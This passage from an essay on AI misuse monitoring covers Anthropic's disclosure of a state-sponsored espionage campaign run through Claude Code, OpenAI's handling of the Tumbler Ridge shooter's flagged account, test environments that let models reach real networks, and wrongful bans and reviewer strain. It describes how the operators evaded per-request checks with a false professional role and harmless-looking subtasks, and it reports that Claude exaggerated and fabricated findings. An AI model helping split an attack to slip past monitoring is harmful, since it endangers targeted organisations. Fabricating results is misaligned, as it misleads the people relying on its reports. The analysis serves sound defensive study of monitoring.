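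Real attackers can also keep each request from looking suspicious. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

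The operators used a false professional role to make the work seem legitimate and divided it into technical tasks that each looked harmless in isolation. According to Anthropic, the sustained nature of the attack eventually revealed them. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, at several per second. That rate indicates automation, but many legitimate businesses also send automated requests that quickly, so speed alone would have been a poor reason to ban anyone.

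After detecting the operation, Anthropic spent ten days working out how far it extended. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long it ran unnoticed, but some targets lost data before Anthropic detected it.

The case is good evidence that watching accounts over time can find an attack that looks harmless one request at a time. It is weaker evidence about how this method compares with scanning individual prompts, because Anthropic doesn't report how many of the prompts its scanners flagged, or whether a stricter threshold would have caught the operation earlier. Anthropic also knows about this campaign only because its monitoring eventually detected it. A group that spread the same requests over several months and many accounts might go undetected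 and therefore unreported.

Anthropic suggests that the case probably reflects how attackers use other leading models too. That is plausible, but the company can see only how its own models are used.

The attackers also kept humans in the loop, to choose the targets and approve the important steps. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing work that had taken Claude one to four hours. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, including login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. A company faces much the same problem when it has an LLM judge mark thousands of conversations and can pay people to read only some of them.

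Afterwards, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data because the operation had produced far more text than they could read unaided.

### The account flagged before Tumbler Ridge

A company that finds a worrying account still has to decide what to do about it. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, two at home and six at a secondary school, and then killed herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

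OpenAI confirmed that its detection efforts, which include "automated tools and human investigations", had identified the account, in a statement quoted by CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy, company says* (2026). CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, adds that the flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated whether to act on the posts, and that some thought the posts pointed to something real.

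The company decided that the account didn't meet its threshold for contacting the police, but published versions of that threshold differ. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, quotes it as an "imminent and credible risk" of serious physical harm to others, while The Standard quotes a "credible or imminent plan". A believable threat with no date could meet the second wording but not the first, which also requires imminence. Reviewers who agreed about what a user meant could therefore reach opposite decisions if they used different wordings.

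The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI told Canada's minister for artificial intelligence in a letter that she had used a second account, which its system for recognising returning banned users had missed. The company discovered the account only after her name became public. This weakens the case for relying on bans alone. A new account lacks the history that made the old one suspicious, so a ban can leave a company knowing less about someone it already considers dangerous.

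OpenAI later revised its rules for contacting the police, lowering the threshold for a referral. The company said it would refer the same account if it discovered it under the new rules, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. Global News, a Canadian broadcaster, asked when OpenAI had put some earlier changes in place and received no answer.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town. The German broadcaster DW quoted British Columbia's premier as calling the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Canada's AI safety institute had access to OpenAI's protocols by 10 April and was writing a report on them, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

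The reviewers in June 2025 had to decide without knowing what would happen, though their decision looks plainly wrong in hindsight. Suppose a company finds 1,000 accounts in a year with similarly worrying content, and one owner will later attack somebody. If the company refers them all, it reports the attacker to the police along with 999 other people, some of whom may be writing fiction or describing a fear. If it refers only the worst 50, it may leave out the attacker. Even if it does refer the attacker, the police might investigate and find no grounds to act.

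The public knows about the Tumbler Ridge account because of what its owner did, but doesn't hear about similar accounts whose owners harmed nobody. To judge whether a threshold is sensible, outsiders would need to know how many accounts reviewers consider at each level of concern, how many they refer and what the police find. Geist argues for more transparency rather than more reporting to the police, and publishing these numbers would be a useful start.

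More reporting also creates opportunities for abuse. The technology news site Futurism asked how OpenAI would deal with people who impersonate someone else and make violent threats to ChatGPT to get armed police sent to that person's home. A reviewer who sees only the conversation may find a fake threat more convincing than a real one, because its author wants it noticed.

### When the test itself does harm

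Assessments can cause incidents of their own. In 2026, misconfigured test environments let models under test reach real organisations. Anthropic disclosed such cases on 30 July and Meta on 5 August, and Google confirmed one in September. Irregular, an outside testing company, was named as the tester in the Meta and Google cases.

A developer can permit an attack on its own model, but not on other organisations' networks that the model reaches, because those organisations had no part in the agreement between developer and tester.

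Tests of how well a model can attack computer systems are particularly prone to this kind of accident. Refusals protect outsiders on an ordinary service, but they get in the way of measuring what the model can do, so most of the protection has to come from the barrier between the test environment and the internet. Before each run, testers can check that the model has no route to outside systems. During the run, someone with the authority to stop it can watch the model's connections, because reviewing the records afterwards can explain an accident but is too late to prevent it.

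Disclosures by three large developers suggest that the problem wasn't confined to one company, although two of the cases involved the same tester and so may share a cause. Calculating an accident rate would require knowing how many comparable tests these companies ran, including the uneventful ones.

### People wrongly flagged

Companies publish little about how often they punish the wrong person. Anthropic (2026) does publish totals for bans and appeals in the second half of 2025, and Anthropic (2025) gives the same totals for the first half:

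| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 690,000 | 1.45 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 |
| Appeals that overturned a ban | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 2.9% | 3.3% |

The 1,700 successful appeals amount to about 0.1% of the bans in that half-year. It would be a mistake to read this as the scanners' false positive rate:

- Many bans may have nothing to do with a scanner, since the total includes breaches of Anthropic's terms of service and its rules on supported countries.
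- Fewer than 4% of banned users appealed in the second half of the year. Others may have opened another account, moved to a competitor or never learned that they could appeal.
- Some appeals probably concern bans from the previous half-year, or were still waiting for a decision when the period ended.

A low success rate could also mean that reviewers tend to confirm a ban because they know the company imposed it, much as the workers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment followed GPT-4's suggestions. Anthropic could measure this by having reviewers judge a sample of cases without knowing whether the user was banned.

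Security staff and system administrators have reason to worry about false alarms, because their ordinary work resembles an attack. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complains that OpenAI deactivated an organisation's account over a supposed safety violation. The user says they had only asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for commands to move their own servers, and that the deactivation notice contained no appeal form. Nobody has verified the story, and the user was guessing at what triggered the flag.

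One remedy is to check who users are before their work triggers a flag. Anthropic's *Safeguards*, an index of its help pages, lists a Cyber Verification Program with its own security requirements. Verification could confirm that a user is a penetration tester, which a scanner can't do. It is less useful to students or hobbyists with no employer to vouch for them, and it requires honest users to disclose more about themselves.

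Novelists can't easily verify themselves in this way, because anybody can write a novel. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published after the Tumbler Ridge attack, acknowledges that people discuss violence in fictional, historical, political and personal ways, and says that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise the difference. But a description as brief as "scenarios involving gun violence" would fit many crime novels. If a company lowers its threshold after missing one attacker, crime writers are among the people most likely to be wrongly flagged. Besides blocking a prompt, the company may let a stranger read an unfinished chapter and may keep it for two years.

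### The strain on reviewers

Reviewing appeals also takes time. If each of the 52,000 appeals Anthropic received in the second half of 2025 took ten minutes to review, the total would be nearly 8,700 hours, or about nine people working full-time for six months. Anthropic warns on its appeals page that replies are taking longer than usual because of a recent launch and a rise in email. A slow correction may harm someone who relies on the service for work nearly as much as no correction at all.

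Some of the material that people review is much more disturbing than an appeal. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the second half of 2025, compared with 613 in the first half. Better detection may explain much of this eightfold rise in reports. Anthropic's earlier account described software that matches uploads against known images, and its later one also mentions classifiers, which can find images that nobody has catalogued. Better detection can also increase the amount of disturbing material that people check, as with the images that OpenAI keeps for manual review.

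Microsoft's published rules protect customers from its reviewers. Reviewers must use secure computers, can look up only flagged material or suspicious patterns of use, and must be in Europe if the customer's service runs there. The same documents include nothing about limits on reviewers' hours, rotation to other work or counselling. Microsoft may well provide these, but customers can't tell from the rules whether a tired or distressed person will judge their prompts.

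Responsibility for a decision can be as hard on reviewers as the content they read. The OpenAI employees who debated the Tumbler Ridge account had to weigh a stranger's privacy against a danger they couldn't measure, and learned eight months later that eight people were dead. With a clear written threshold, no single reviewer has to decide alone how much risk the company should accept.
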